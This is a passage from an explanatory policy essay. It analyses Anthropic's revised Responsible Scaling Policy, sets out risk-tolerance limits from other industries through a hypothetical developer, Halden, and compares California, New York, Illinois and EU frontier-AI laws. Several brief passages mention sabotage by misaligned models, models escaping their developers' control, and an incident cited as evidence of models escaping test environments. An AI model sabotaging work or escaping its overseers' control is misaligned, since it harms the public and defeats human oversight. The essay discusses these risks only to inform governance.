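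Version 3, published on 24 February 2026, made the exception the default. GovAI explains that Anthropic used to start from strict future safeguards, which it could lower if rivals were lax. It now starts from more modest ones and promises more only if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. The old and new rules would often lead to the same result if Anthropic always knew what its rivals were doing, but Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it often will not. In cases of doubt, the modest safeguards now apply instead of the strict ones.

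The change removed the promise that had attracted the most attention. Anthropic had called its earlier policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection, which implied that it would pause if it could not provide it. The new version also moves the protection of model weights against state-level thieves to a list of recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections and said it would maintain or improve them.

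Under the recommendations, a developer should generally make a "strong argument" that its models will not make a catastrophe significantly more likely. Anthropic expects to meet this standard for known weapons and for sabotage by misaligned models. It does not predict this for novel weapons or automated research, where the dangers are greater.

Anthropic justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem, which no developer can solve alone. It argues that if one company paused while others continued with weak protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not happened yet, but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

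Anthropic gave more practical reasons in its announcement. It had found its thresholds much more ambiguous than it expected, so its own caution did little to persuade other companies or governments to act. The US government had prioritised competitiveness and growth. Some of the strongest safeguards might also be impossible for one company to achieve. RAND, a US research organisation, says that its highest security standard for model weights is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have kept its old structure and defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would undermine the purpose of the policy.

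The collective-action problem is real, but it justifies a particular release only if rivals would continue much as before when Anthropic paused, and if Anthropic's work at the frontier does more good than the harm it causes by pressing others to move faster. Anthropic knows more about its own research than outsiders do, but it has a strong financial interest in concluding that these conditions hold. Any developer that considers itself more careful than another can make the same argument. Campos raised this objection to the "white knight clause" in 2023.

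Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said it made no sense to stop if others were going ahead and Anthropic was "not actually contributing any additional risk to the ecosystem". Anthropic would add no risk only if rivals' models could fully replace its own for every dangerous purpose, which is least likely when Anthropic has the most capable model.

### What Anthropic promises instead

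An appendix to the policy sets out what Anthropic will do in certain competitive situations. In the table, a "highly capable" model is one that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay as needed until it has one or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
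| Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed those competitors' overall protection for its own highly capable models, and to delay as needed until it does |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
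| A close competitor has weaker safeguards | Nothing specific |

The case in the last row is missing from the list in Anthropic's appendix, as Mowshowitz noticed. He considers it the most likely case, and presumes that Anthropic would go ahead as long as it thought its safeguards were sufficiently better than the competitor's. Anthropic says that the appendix does not stop it from pausing in other circumstances, and that it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer. This statement of intent leaves the decision entirely to the company.

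The two promises to delay also do not cover a model whose only serious danger is its help with biological weapons, because they apply only to highly capable models. Anthropic disclosed in November 2026 that it had crossed the research threshold, which could make the promises relevant for the first time. Whether it now has to delay anything depends on how it classifies its next models and what it knows about its competitors.

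Anthropic replaced its promise to pause with new duties to explain itself. In its Risk Reports, it must acknowledge when it believes a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from other developers' models. For each threat, it must analyse the risk that remains after safeguards. It must also say whether the benefits justify the risks and, if so, why.

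Anthropic has further duties if it concludes that AI systems like its own are creating high risk across the industry and relies partly on marginal risk to justify continuing. It must describe how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', how the comparison affected its assessment, and what benefits it sees in continuing. It must also report what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

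If marginal risk plays a "major role" in a decision to proceed, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer cannot approve the Risk Report without the approval of the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of its directors.

These duties partly address the problem of small increases in risk. If each report describes absolute risk honestly, a reader who compares several can see the risk rising even when no single model added much. Approval by the trustees also involves people who do not profit from a release. But the policy does not set a maximum level of absolute risk.

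A developer could also avoid the extra approval by basing its report mainly on the model's benefits and mentioning rivals only in support. The approval of the two executives, who give final approval in ordinary cases, would then be enough. The policy does not say who decides how large a role the comparison with rivals played.

### Is an honest warning better than a broken promise?

GovAI's first reaction to version 3 was "rather negative", mainly because Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause. Breaking that promise would have brought heavy scrutiny from the public and possibly from regulators, and an actual pause would have been a credible sign that the company took the danger seriously. Under the new policy, Anthropic could fully disclose in a published report that the risk is unacceptably high and still justify release, and GovAI does not expect this to bring the same scrutiny. This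 has not happened with automated research, where Anthropic rated the risk low or very low in its two 2026 reports.

GovAI viewed the policy more favourably after studying it closely. It had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and the old promise had contained an escape clause. GovAI would rather a company be honest about its limits than retain a commitment it will not follow. It also values the Risk Reports because they cover models that Anthropic uses only internally and explain why the company decided to proceed, which no other leading developer did in a structured way. A separate Frontier Safety Roadmap lists concrete safety goals that outsiders can use to judge Anthropic's progress.

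GovAI's support depends on how Anthropic carries out the policy and how competitors respond. Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact. Other companies might copy the weaker promises without copying the reports. GovAI also argues that if Anthropic believes only collective action can solve the problem, it should push harder for regulation than it has.

Mowshowitz agrees that announcing the change was better than quietly breaking the old rules, and he does not think Anthropic should have paused just because it once said it would. But he objects that people relied on the promise when they decided whether to support the company, and that Anthropic benefited from their trust. He cites an earlier exchange in which Evan Hubinger told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic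 employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Hubinger has since replied that he was describing where the limits were, not promising that they would never move.

Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports the new policy, concedes that Anthropic and many of its staff, himself included, presented the commitments as more ironclad than they turned out to be, and that they deserve criticism for it. GovAI also faults the company for not correcting the impression that the promise was binding.

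The loss of trust could weaken the new promises too. Anthropic's offer to match careful competitors can encourage caution only if those competitors believe it, and they have just seen the company withdraw a stronger commitment. However, the new offer may be easier to believe, because a company that slows down only when its rivals do has less reason to abandon its promise under pressure.

Mowshowitz would not be reassured even if Anthropic kept a promise to do as well as its rivals, because "reality does not grade on a curve". If a model helps somebody start a pandemic, the harm to the victims is the same even if other companies had worse safeguards.

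He also slightly overstates the case when he says that the policy has no gate before deployment and that Anthropic "can just release things". The Responsible Scaling Officer's duties include approving relevant deployment decisions, and Anthropic must publish a separate risk analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. But the policy sets no minimum standard for that approval, and full Risk Reports come every three to six months, so Anthropic could release several models between them. Mowshowitz wants the board and the trust to approve any substantial increase in capability. GovAI similarly suggests that the board sign off on models above a certain level. Either rule would close the gap in the current approval process, because it would apply however executives described the role of marginal risk.

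According to Mowshowitz, Chris Painter of METR was concerned that without thresholds that could halt development, there might be a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger increases slowly and no single moment sets off an alarm. A moving baseline permits this kind of gradual increase. Anthropic's policy still contains thresholds, and the one for novel weapons has a fixed baseline, but crossing it no longer carries the threat of a pause.

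Much therefore depends on who judges whether a company has made a "strong argument" for safety. Mowshowitz assumes that Anthropic will judge its own, and says he would not trust OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI to do the same. He acknowledges the objection that a government with a veto over releases could use it as leverage over the companies. Anthropic says in its policy that third parties should ideally decide which developers must make such arguments and whether the arguments are adequate. Until such third parties exist, Anthropic's executives make that judgement, and the board and the trust join them only when marginal risk plays a major role.

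## How much risk is acceptable, and by what comparison

A developer cannot determine how much risk is too much by comparing itself with rivals, because every company in the comparison may be too dangerous. Regulators of nuclear plants, aircraft and chemical works have dealt with this question for decades and have often set numerical limits. Those limits give a rough idea of what a limit on AI risk would involve, although the regulators could rely on things that AI lacks, such as long accident records.

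### Limits in other industries

The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, sorts risks into three regions. It rules out risks in the top region whatever the benefits, apart from exceptional cases, and regards those in the bottom region as broadly acceptable. People tolerate the risks in between for the sake of some benefit, as long as the operator keeps them as low as reasonably practicable. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* places the upper boundary at a yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000 for a worker and 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, and the lower boundary at 1 in a million for both. HSE calls these figures guidelines and says the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999–2000, for example, about 1 in 21,000 British construction workers died at work.

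The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) compares nuclear risk with the risks people already face. For an average person living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. NRC's *Nuclear Reactor Risk* gives the same percentage for cancer deaths, relative to cancer deaths from all other causes. Nuclear regulators also monitor an earlier event, damage to the reactor core. According to NRC (2000), the commission's advisers had recommended that limiting core damage to a frequency of 1 in 10,000 a year become a fundamental goal. Engineers can estimate core damage more easily than eventual deaths, much as AI developers can test a capability more easily than they can predict the resulting harm to people.

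*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that in US aviation, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. A fleet that flew ten million hours a year at exactly that rate would average one such failure per century. The unit matters as much as the number, because a tiny risk per hour adds up over enough hours, just as a tiny risk per user of an AI model adds up over enough users.

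Limits on individual risk work badly for a danger that reaches everyone. If an activity exposed all eight billion people to HSE's upper limit on risk to the public, about 800,000 would die each year. Even at the level HSE calls broadly acceptable, 8,000 would die each year. HSE acknowledges that a low average risk to each person can add up to an unacceptable total across a population.

Below the upper limit, British operators must still reduce risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. HSE traces this duty to *Edwards v National Coal Board*, in which the Court of Appeal held that cost should count for less as the risk grows. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, now withdrawn, applied the duty to major chemical hazards ("ALARP" means "as low as reasonably practicable"). It mentions a suggested maximum of ten for the ratio of cost to benefit,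 and puts the 2008 value of preventing one statistical death at about £1.65 million.

Suppose a new safeguard for Halden's model Larch would cut the yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million. On average it would prevent 0.009 deaths a year, a benefit worth about £15,000. At a ratio of ten, Halden would have to adopt the safeguard if it cost less than about £150,000 a year. That is very little for an AI company, so this duty alone would give weak protection against rare disasters.

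However, HSE also expects operators to follow established good practice regardless of their risk estimates. Under the same guidance, operators ask what more they could do to reduce the risk and why they have not done it. To answer, Halden would have to list the safeguards it rejected and defend each decision. It does not have to do this to claim that its existing safeguards are sufficient.

### From 50 deaths to 1,000

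HSE has a separate criterion for accidents that kill many people at once. It regards the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people as intolerable if the estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The criterion comes from a study of industrial sites at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Parliament discussed the risk there, and ministers judged it only just tolerable after improvements.

To apply the criterion to larger disasters, somebody has to choose how the limit changes with the number of deaths. HSE's withdrawn guidance assumes that it falls in proportion:

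yearly limit for N or more deaths = (1 / 5,000) × (50 / N)

For 1,000 deaths, the limit is 1 in 100,000 a year. Multiplying deaths by frequency gives 0.01 deaths a year in both cases.

Suppose Halden applied this limit to the risk that Larch adds to what a search engine already makes possible. It could estimate that risk as follows:

added yearly risk = serious attempts per year × share that get past the safeguards × added chance of success × chance that a success kills 1,000 or more

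This estimate assumes that one person makes a serious attempt each year and that one in ten successful attempts kills at least 1,000 people. Halden's safeguards let one attempt in ten through, and Larch then adds 1.5 percentage points to the chance of success. The added risk of an attack that deadly is 1 × 0.1 × 0.015 × 0.1, or about 1 in 6,700 a year, which is fifteen times the limit.

To meet the limit, Halden's safeguards would have to stop all but one attempt in 150. If ten people made serious attempts each year, the safeguards would have to stop all but one in 1,500. Even then, Larch would only just be tolerable. HSE assumes in its guidance that a risk becomes broadly acceptable at about a hundredth of the upper limit.

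The proportional rule is a value judgement, because it treats 1,000 deaths in one disaster as being as bad as 1,000 deaths in separate accidents. Someone might think the disaster is worse, since it can overwhelm hospitals and destroy the community that would have helped survivors recover. They might therefore want the limit to fall with the square of the number of deaths.

| Deaths in one event | Limit falls in proportion to deaths | Limit falls with the square of deaths |
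|---|---|---|
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 a year | 1 in 5,000 a year |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in 2 million a year |
| 1 million or more | 1 in 100 million a year | 1 in 2 trillion a year |

Accident statistics could not settle whether deaths in disasters should be given extra weight. The argument for the proportional rule, which gives them none, is that the extra money spent preventing them could have saved more people from ordinary accidents. HSE's documents differ on the question. Its withdrawn guidance notes that research has questioned extra weight for large disasters, and favours judging by expected deaths. But HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* quotes legal guidance that a judgement of gross disproportion should take account of "large numbers of people being killed in one go".

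HSE also warns that its criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations, and may not suit even a burst dam or a crush in a stadium. The criterion was less strict in practice than it looks, because HSE's policy at the time of the withdrawn guidance was not to force operators to reduce risks on these grounds alone. Other authorities have chosen very different limits. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of 1,000 deaths ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion. A developer that promised to meet "the standard of other industries" could therefore choose among limits that differ by a factor of 100,000.

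### Basing capability thresholds on risk

Koessler and colleagues propose using risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds. A company would first state how much risk is acceptable. It would then build a risk model that traces the steps from an AI system's abilities to the harm, and use it to find the level of ability at which the risk would become too high. Its staff could keep testing for abilities as they do now. Halden, for instance, could replace its threshold of "significant" help with the amount of help that, with its planned safeguards in place, would push the added risk above 1 in 100,000 a year.

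Setting a limit on risk in advance would make it possible to say that a capability threshold is too high or too low. It would also let a company compare dangers in the same units, so that it did not accidentally guard against cyberattacks far more strictly than against biological weapons. The company would find it harder to decide, after seeing a risk estimate, that the estimate was acceptable, but it could still choose whichever safeguards reduced the risk most cheaply.

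Koessler and colleagues recommend that, for now, companies use risk thresholds to inform release decisions but not to determine them. For example, if an estimate exceeded the threshold, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests. Koessler and colleagues think the estimates are too unreliable for a larger role. AI has caused few of the relevant disasters, so the estimates come mostly from risk models and expert judgement. A company that wants to release a model also has an incentive to produce a low estimate, and a precise figure can make a biased guess look scientific.

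Halden's calculation shows how large the uncertainty can be. Suppose its best estimate of the added risk is 1 in 100,000 a year, but each of the four inputs could be ten times too high or too low. If the errors are independent and roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, they combine to a factor of about 100 in either direction (10 to the power of √4). The true figure could plausibly be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10 million a year.

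A laboratory trial like the one with 153 novices can narrow part of this range by improving the estimate of how much a model helps, but it cannot show how many people will try to build a weapon. Koessler and colleagues point out that governments hold the intelligence about attackers while companies know what their models can do, so neither can complete the calculation alone.

Stelling and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, none of the twelve developers they assessed had published probability and severity scores for its risk models or described how it had decided what risk to tolerate. xAI came closest to publishing a risk model. It listed five steps towards a biological weapon but gave no probabilities for them. NVIDIA had a formula that multiplied likelihood, severity and observability, but did not appear to apply it to particular scenarios.

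### Unjustified confidence or false precision

Some critics think the missing numbers hide a more basic error. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer examined the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as they stood in early 2025. The three wrote the essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published it as their own view.

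They argue that a company can reasonably proceed only if the total risk is acceptable, and that this total includes dangers nobody has listed, abilities the tests missed and safeguards that failed unnoticed. The frameworks mostly deal with dangers that staff have already identified. A company that keeps building models on that basis acts as if the other risks are very small in total, but it never gives a reason to think so.

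Collman and colleagues' best example is persuasion. Anthropic's policy at the time left persuasion out of its commitments because the company did not yet understand it well enough, even though the same policy called for a compelling case that Anthropic was not overlooking any threat that posed a substantial risk. Collman and colleagues point out that not understanding a danger is no evidence that it is small.

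They also note that Anthropic promised to consider whether any single omitted threat was substantial, but not whether the omitted threats posed a substantial risk together. If a company leaves out twenty independent threats because each has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does so is about 2%.

Collman and colleagues want companies to publish estimates of the total risk, the reliability of their safeguards, the chance that a test misses a dangerous ability, and the residual risk they would accept. They point out that NASA often publishes both its estimates of catastrophic failure and the thresholds at which it would stop.

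Collman and colleagues argue that even a guess at the risk to the nearest factor of ten is useful, because a 20% chance of disaster calls for very different decisions from a 0.2% chance. The obvious objection is that such numbers would be falsely precise. Nobody can count the dangers that nobody has thought of, and a company that published "0.3%" might persuade readers that it had measured the risk. Collman and colleagues would accept an openly rough statement, such as a 5% chance of catastrophe through routes the company has not anticipated.

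This answers the objection to publishing estimates, particularly if companies give ranges and explain them. But it does not show that a company can use the estimates to prove it has met a strict limit. Halden's range includes values a hundred times higher than the limit and values a hundred times lower. If Halden may release Larch whenever its best estimate is within the limit, the public will be exposed to more risk than the limit allows when that estimate is too low. Requiring the whole range to be within the limit would shift the burden of the uncertainty to Halden, which would probably have to delay the release.

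HSE allows the second approach. It says that when likelihoods are very uncertain, a decision may need to focus more on how bad the consequences would be. *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* adds that regulators can use the three regions even for risks that nobody can quantify. A regulator could therefore declare a risk unacceptable without inventing a probability for it.

Collman and colleagues go beyond their evidence twice. They suspect that companies avoid the calculation because an honest answer would make continued development look reckless. That is possible, but companies may not have published it simply because it is difficult. Collman and colleagues also believe that extinction-scale disasters are very likely, though they say readers can see the gaps in the frameworks without sharing this view.

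Some of the documents have since improved. Anthropic's policy now requires the company to assess the overall level of risk in its Risk Reports. This partly meets the demand for a total, but the company does not have to express that risk as a probability.

### Attackers, missing records and people who never agreed

An attacker, unlike a faulty valve in a chemical plant, will look for the weakest safeguard, try again after a refusal and share whatever works. If Halden's safeguards stop 99% of the methods its staff have tested, an attacker who finds one of the remaining methods can use it every time. A failure rate measured last month may therefore be far too low today. Halden can still set a limit on the risk, but it has to keep revising its estimate, and it can't treat each safeguard's failures as independent when the same attacker is working against all of them.

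Accident records are also much less help for AI. By the formula for clean tests, establishing with 95% confidence that the yearly rate of attacks was below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 years without an attack. Chemical engineers cannot wait that long either, but they can measure how often pumps and valves fail and combine the results. AI developers have fewer stable parts to measure, and they replace the whole system every few months. Koessler and colleagues suggest collecting data on near misses and small-scale harm. Events like the break-in at Hugging Face could improve estimates of how often models escape their test environments, although a single incident is weak evidence of a rate.

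The people at risk from an AI model may have no connection with it. HSE's upper limit on risk is ten times stricter for the public than for workers, and HSE describes the public's risk as "imposed on them". Residents near a proposed plant can object to it, and the UK Parliament discussed the danger to residents of Canvey Island. If somebody used Larch to start a pandemic, the disease could kill people in countries where Halden has no customers and whose governments have never considered the model. This is a reason to use a limit at least as strict as HSE's limit for the public, and arguably a much stricter one.

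The people who benefit may also differ from those who bear the risk. US regulators can compare nuclear power with other ways of generating electricity, because people near a plant need electricity from somewhere. Larch would mainly benefit Halden's shareholders and customers, though a medical discovery could help almost anyone. Maritime regulators have used company revenue to estimate an activity's benefit to society, and then calculated how much risk that benefit could justify. Koessler and colleagues object that revenue would miss benefits such as fundamental scientific advances. Revenue could also overstate the benefits to people who bear the risk, because Halden's revenue doesn't benefit someone who never uses Larch.

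These differences make it unsafe to copy a number from another industry. A document on the tolerability of nuclear risk, published by the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), says that different industries need not have the same limits, but that the need to be clear about what the risks are, and within what limits to regulate them, does not vary. The case for stating a limit therefore holds despite most of the differences between AI and a chemical plant, even if those differences undermine the case for borrowing HSE's figure.

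### Deaths and dollars on one scale

Companies have to compare different kinds of harm to decide which danger to work on first. Some of their published definitions pair a number of deaths with a sum of money, which suggests how much financial loss they treat as equivalent to one death.

| Document | Deaths | Financial damage | Damage treated as equal to one death |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI's risk framework | More than 100 | More than $1 billion | About $10 million |
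| OpenAI's governance framework | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | About $20 million |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Roughly $100 million |

The last column is only an inference, since the companies may have picked round numbers. But the differences matter. Suppose a cyberattack costs businesses $10 billion and kills nobody. It would be as serious as an attack that killed 1,000 people at xAI's ratio, and about 100 people at the Preparedness Framework's. HSE's figure of £1.65 million per death would give the financial loss more weight than any of these ratios do.

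A single scale would let Halden spend its safety budget where it prevented the most harm, but somebody would first have to choose how much weight to give each kind of harm. HSE says there are no generally agreed weights even for comparing deaths, such as a child's and an elderly person's. The problem is worse for harms that could affect future generations irreversibly. If a disaster killed everyone, counting only the eight billion people alive would leave out everyone who might have lived later.

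Halden could avoid choosing a ratio by setting one limit for deaths and another for financial losses. This would stop it from using a small financial benefit to excuse a high risk to life. It would still have to decide which limit to work towards first if it couldn't afford to meet both.

### Weighing the benefits, and who may do it

Anthropic makes what it calls a risk-benefit determination, a judgement on whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. The company can consider everything discussed above, including who is at risk and who gains, but its policy does not specify how much weight any of it should have.

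Suppose Larch speeds up medical research enough to save 500 lives a year, but adds a 1-in-6,700 yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people. The attack risk amounts to an expected 0.15 deaths a year, so a simple comparison of lives overwhelmingly favours release. But the added risk is fifteen times the limit derived from HSE's criterion. Under HSE's approach, Halden would have to reduce the risk before Larch's benefits could count, unless there were exceptional reasons to go ahead.

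If Halden's figures are right, refusing to release Larch would result in hundreds of deaths and prevent, on average, less than one. That is a serious objection to any fixed limit. A supporter of the limit could reply that both figures come from Halden, which profits if the comparison favours release, and that the limit protects people if Halden is wrong. They could also argue that nobody may expose strangers to such a danger without their consent, even to save a larger number of others.

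HSE says that fixed limits can lead regulators to plan for unrealistic worst cases at excessive cost, and that a pure comparison of costs and benefits sets no upper bound on risk. Its three regions are a compromise, with an upper limit on risk and a comparison of costs and benefits below it. In its determination, Anthropic compares costs and benefits but sets no upper limit.

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer normally make that decision, and they can consider benefits that a regulator might overlook. But technical knowledge is not enough to decide how many deaths would be acceptable in return for faster research, and their expertise gives them no special authority over the people at risk. Koessler and colleagues conclude that regulators are the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds, though they encourage companies to experiment in the meantime.

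A public process can also lead to stricter rules than risk estimates alone would justify. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, the British government proposed licensing adventure centres, even though deaths at them had been rare. The public supported the proposal in a consultation, and the rules took effect in 1996. HSE treats this as a legitimate result because people expected an especially high standard of care for the young.

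A national regulator would still represent only some of the people at risk. The British government could decide what danger British residents should accept from Larch, but it has no mandate from people in Brazil or India who would face the same pandemic. An international agreement would have a better claim to represent them. Until there is one, a national limit would at least let some of the people at risk vote out those who set it.

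## What disclosure laws require and what they permit

California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on frontier AI, but none limits how much risk a model may pose. The laws require a large developer to publish a safety framework, follow it and report on the dangers it finds. The European Union's rules are stricter. A company that signs the EU's Code of Practice may proceed with a model only if it judges the risk acceptable, although it writes its own criteria for what is acceptable.

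### The laws side by side

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation, reproduces the law's text. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect in January 2027, but Illinois delays some duties until 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

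| Law | Who is covered | What the company must disclose | Can anyone forbid a release because it is too dangerous? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | A framework, a report with each new model, serious incidents, and confidential summaries of the risk from internal use | No | $1 million per violation |
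| New York, RAISE Act (final version) | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | The same, plus a statement of ownership and contacts | No | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The same | The same, plus a yearly independent audit of compliance | No | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations | A framework and model reports to the EU's AI Office, with public summaries where these help to reduce risk | Yes: signatories must not proceed if they judge the risk unacceptable, and the European Commission can demand that a company restrict or withdraw a model | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

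The American laws share most of their wording. Each defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. If a hacker used Halden's model Larch to write attack tools but directed the attack on a hospital network himself, any resulting deaths would probably fall outside this definition.

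The definition is stricter than some company frameworks on comparisons with rivals. It excludes information that is publicly available in similar form only if the source is something "other than a foundation model". Halden could therefore discount information a graduate would find with a search engine, but not information they could get only from a rival's model.

A framework must cover ten topics, including the company's capability thresholds, its safeguards and how it reviews both before a release. California requires the company to describe how it "approaches" each topic, and New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. Neither state specifies where a company should set its thresholds or how effective its safeguards must be.

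When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It can do this in a system card published on the day of release. The developer may redact trade secrets and material whose publication would endanger public safety or security, as long as it explains the redactions where it can and keeps the unredacted information for five years.

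California's government also receives information that the public does not. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risk from models they use internally, and these summaries are exempt from public records requests. Developers must report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours in ordinary cases. SB 53 also protects safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger to the attorney general, even if their employer has broken no law. But the attorney general could not use SB 53 to stop a model's release.

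Smaller developers of frontier models have lighter duties, such as publishing a model's release date and intended uses, reporting incidents and not making false statements about catastrophic risk. The penalty sections of the California and New York laws name only large developers, so it is unclear what would happen to a smaller one that ignored these duties.

Illinois is the first state to require yearly independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor sees unredacted documents and reports whether the company has "substantially complied" with its duties, including following its own framework. An auditor could find that Halden had skipped a test it promised to run, but could not check Larch against a statutory limit on risk, because the law sets none.

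By the estimate in the previous section, Larch adds a 1-in-6,700 yearly chance of an attack that kills at least 1,000 people. Halden could publish that figure in Larch's system card, release the model the same day and still comply with SB 53, as long as its own framework allowed the release.

### How the ban on unreasonable risk disappeared

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, such as mass deaths from a biological weapon. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. He then convened a group of experts, whose report led to SB 53. In its analysis of SB 53, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the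 new bill "much narrower than its predecessor" and its approach "very light-touch".

New York's legislature passed a similar ban in June 2025. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) would have barred a large company from putting a frontier model into use when that posed "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". It defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The ban covered most of a company's own use of a model as well as its release to customers. The attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction, and fines could have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

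The final law contains no such ban. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repealed the earlier text and replaced it with one much closer to California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, reports that the requirements became weaker after pressure from the technology industry. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms that the amendment removed the ban. It also lists a yearly audit among the dropped requirements, but the bill passed in June 2025 did not contain one.

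New York's ban would have left much open to dispute, because the bill did not define "unreasonable". Halden could have argued that Larch's risk was reasonable because its medical research would save lives, but a court could have overruled Halden. This differs greatly from the present law, under which nobody outside the company decides before a release whether the risk is reasonable.

Preventing a release would still have been difficult. Halden would have had to send the attorney general its safety protocol before deploying Larch, but it would only have had to keep its test results on file. The attorney general might not have learned how dangerous Larch was until customers had it. The ban would probably have worked mainly by making executives fear a lawsuit and by letting a court order a model off the market.

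New York's final law does include one condition for operating a model in the state. A large developer must file a statement that gives its name, addresses, main owners and contacts, and pay its share of the regulator's costs. Failing to file can cost $1,000 a day. The condition is the same whether a model is harmless or dangerous, so Halden could release a dangerous model without breaking this rule if it had filed and paid.

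SB 53 also overrides any local law adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. San Francisco, for example, could not impose a limit by passing its own version of SB 1047.

The European Code of Practice requires companies that sign it to decide whether a systemic risk is acceptable before they put a model on the market, a step that California and New York do not require. A company must set out in advance how it will make that decision, and it must allow a margin for error. If the risk is not acceptable, the company has to reduce it before going ahead. Halden could not satisfy the Code by publishing its 1-in-6,700 estimate without saying whether the public should have to bear that risk.

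The Code contains no number either, so Halden could still set itself a generous criterion, but it would have to justify that criterion to the AI Office, and the Commission can demand changes if it disagrees. The possible fines are also much larger in Europe, where a company with $20 billion in yearly turnover could owe up to $600 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California. Companies that refuse to sign the Code still have a legal duty to assess and reduce systemic risks.

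### Why legislators started with disclosure

The best argument for disclosure laws is that legislators did not know enough to write anything stricter. Newsom's expert group published the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. It argued that AI companies hold most of the evidence about their models' dangers, and recommended a "trust but verify" approach in which companies explain their practices and others are given the means to check them. The report gave the example of tobacco companies, which had kept their own research on smoking from the public. If they had been required to publish it, governments could have acted decades earlier.

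Another reason is that AI changes faster than legislatures can amend statutes, so a limit that made sense for the models of 2024 might now be useless or harmful. A duty to describe current practice goes out of date more slowly, because the company has to review its framework every year. SB 53 also requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's main definitions every year, and New York's regulator can add reporting requirements without a new statute.

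A modest disclosure law was also easier to pass, and it may protect people better than a stricter bill that the governor vetoes. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53 a year later, describing it as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York and Illinois have since copied much of it.

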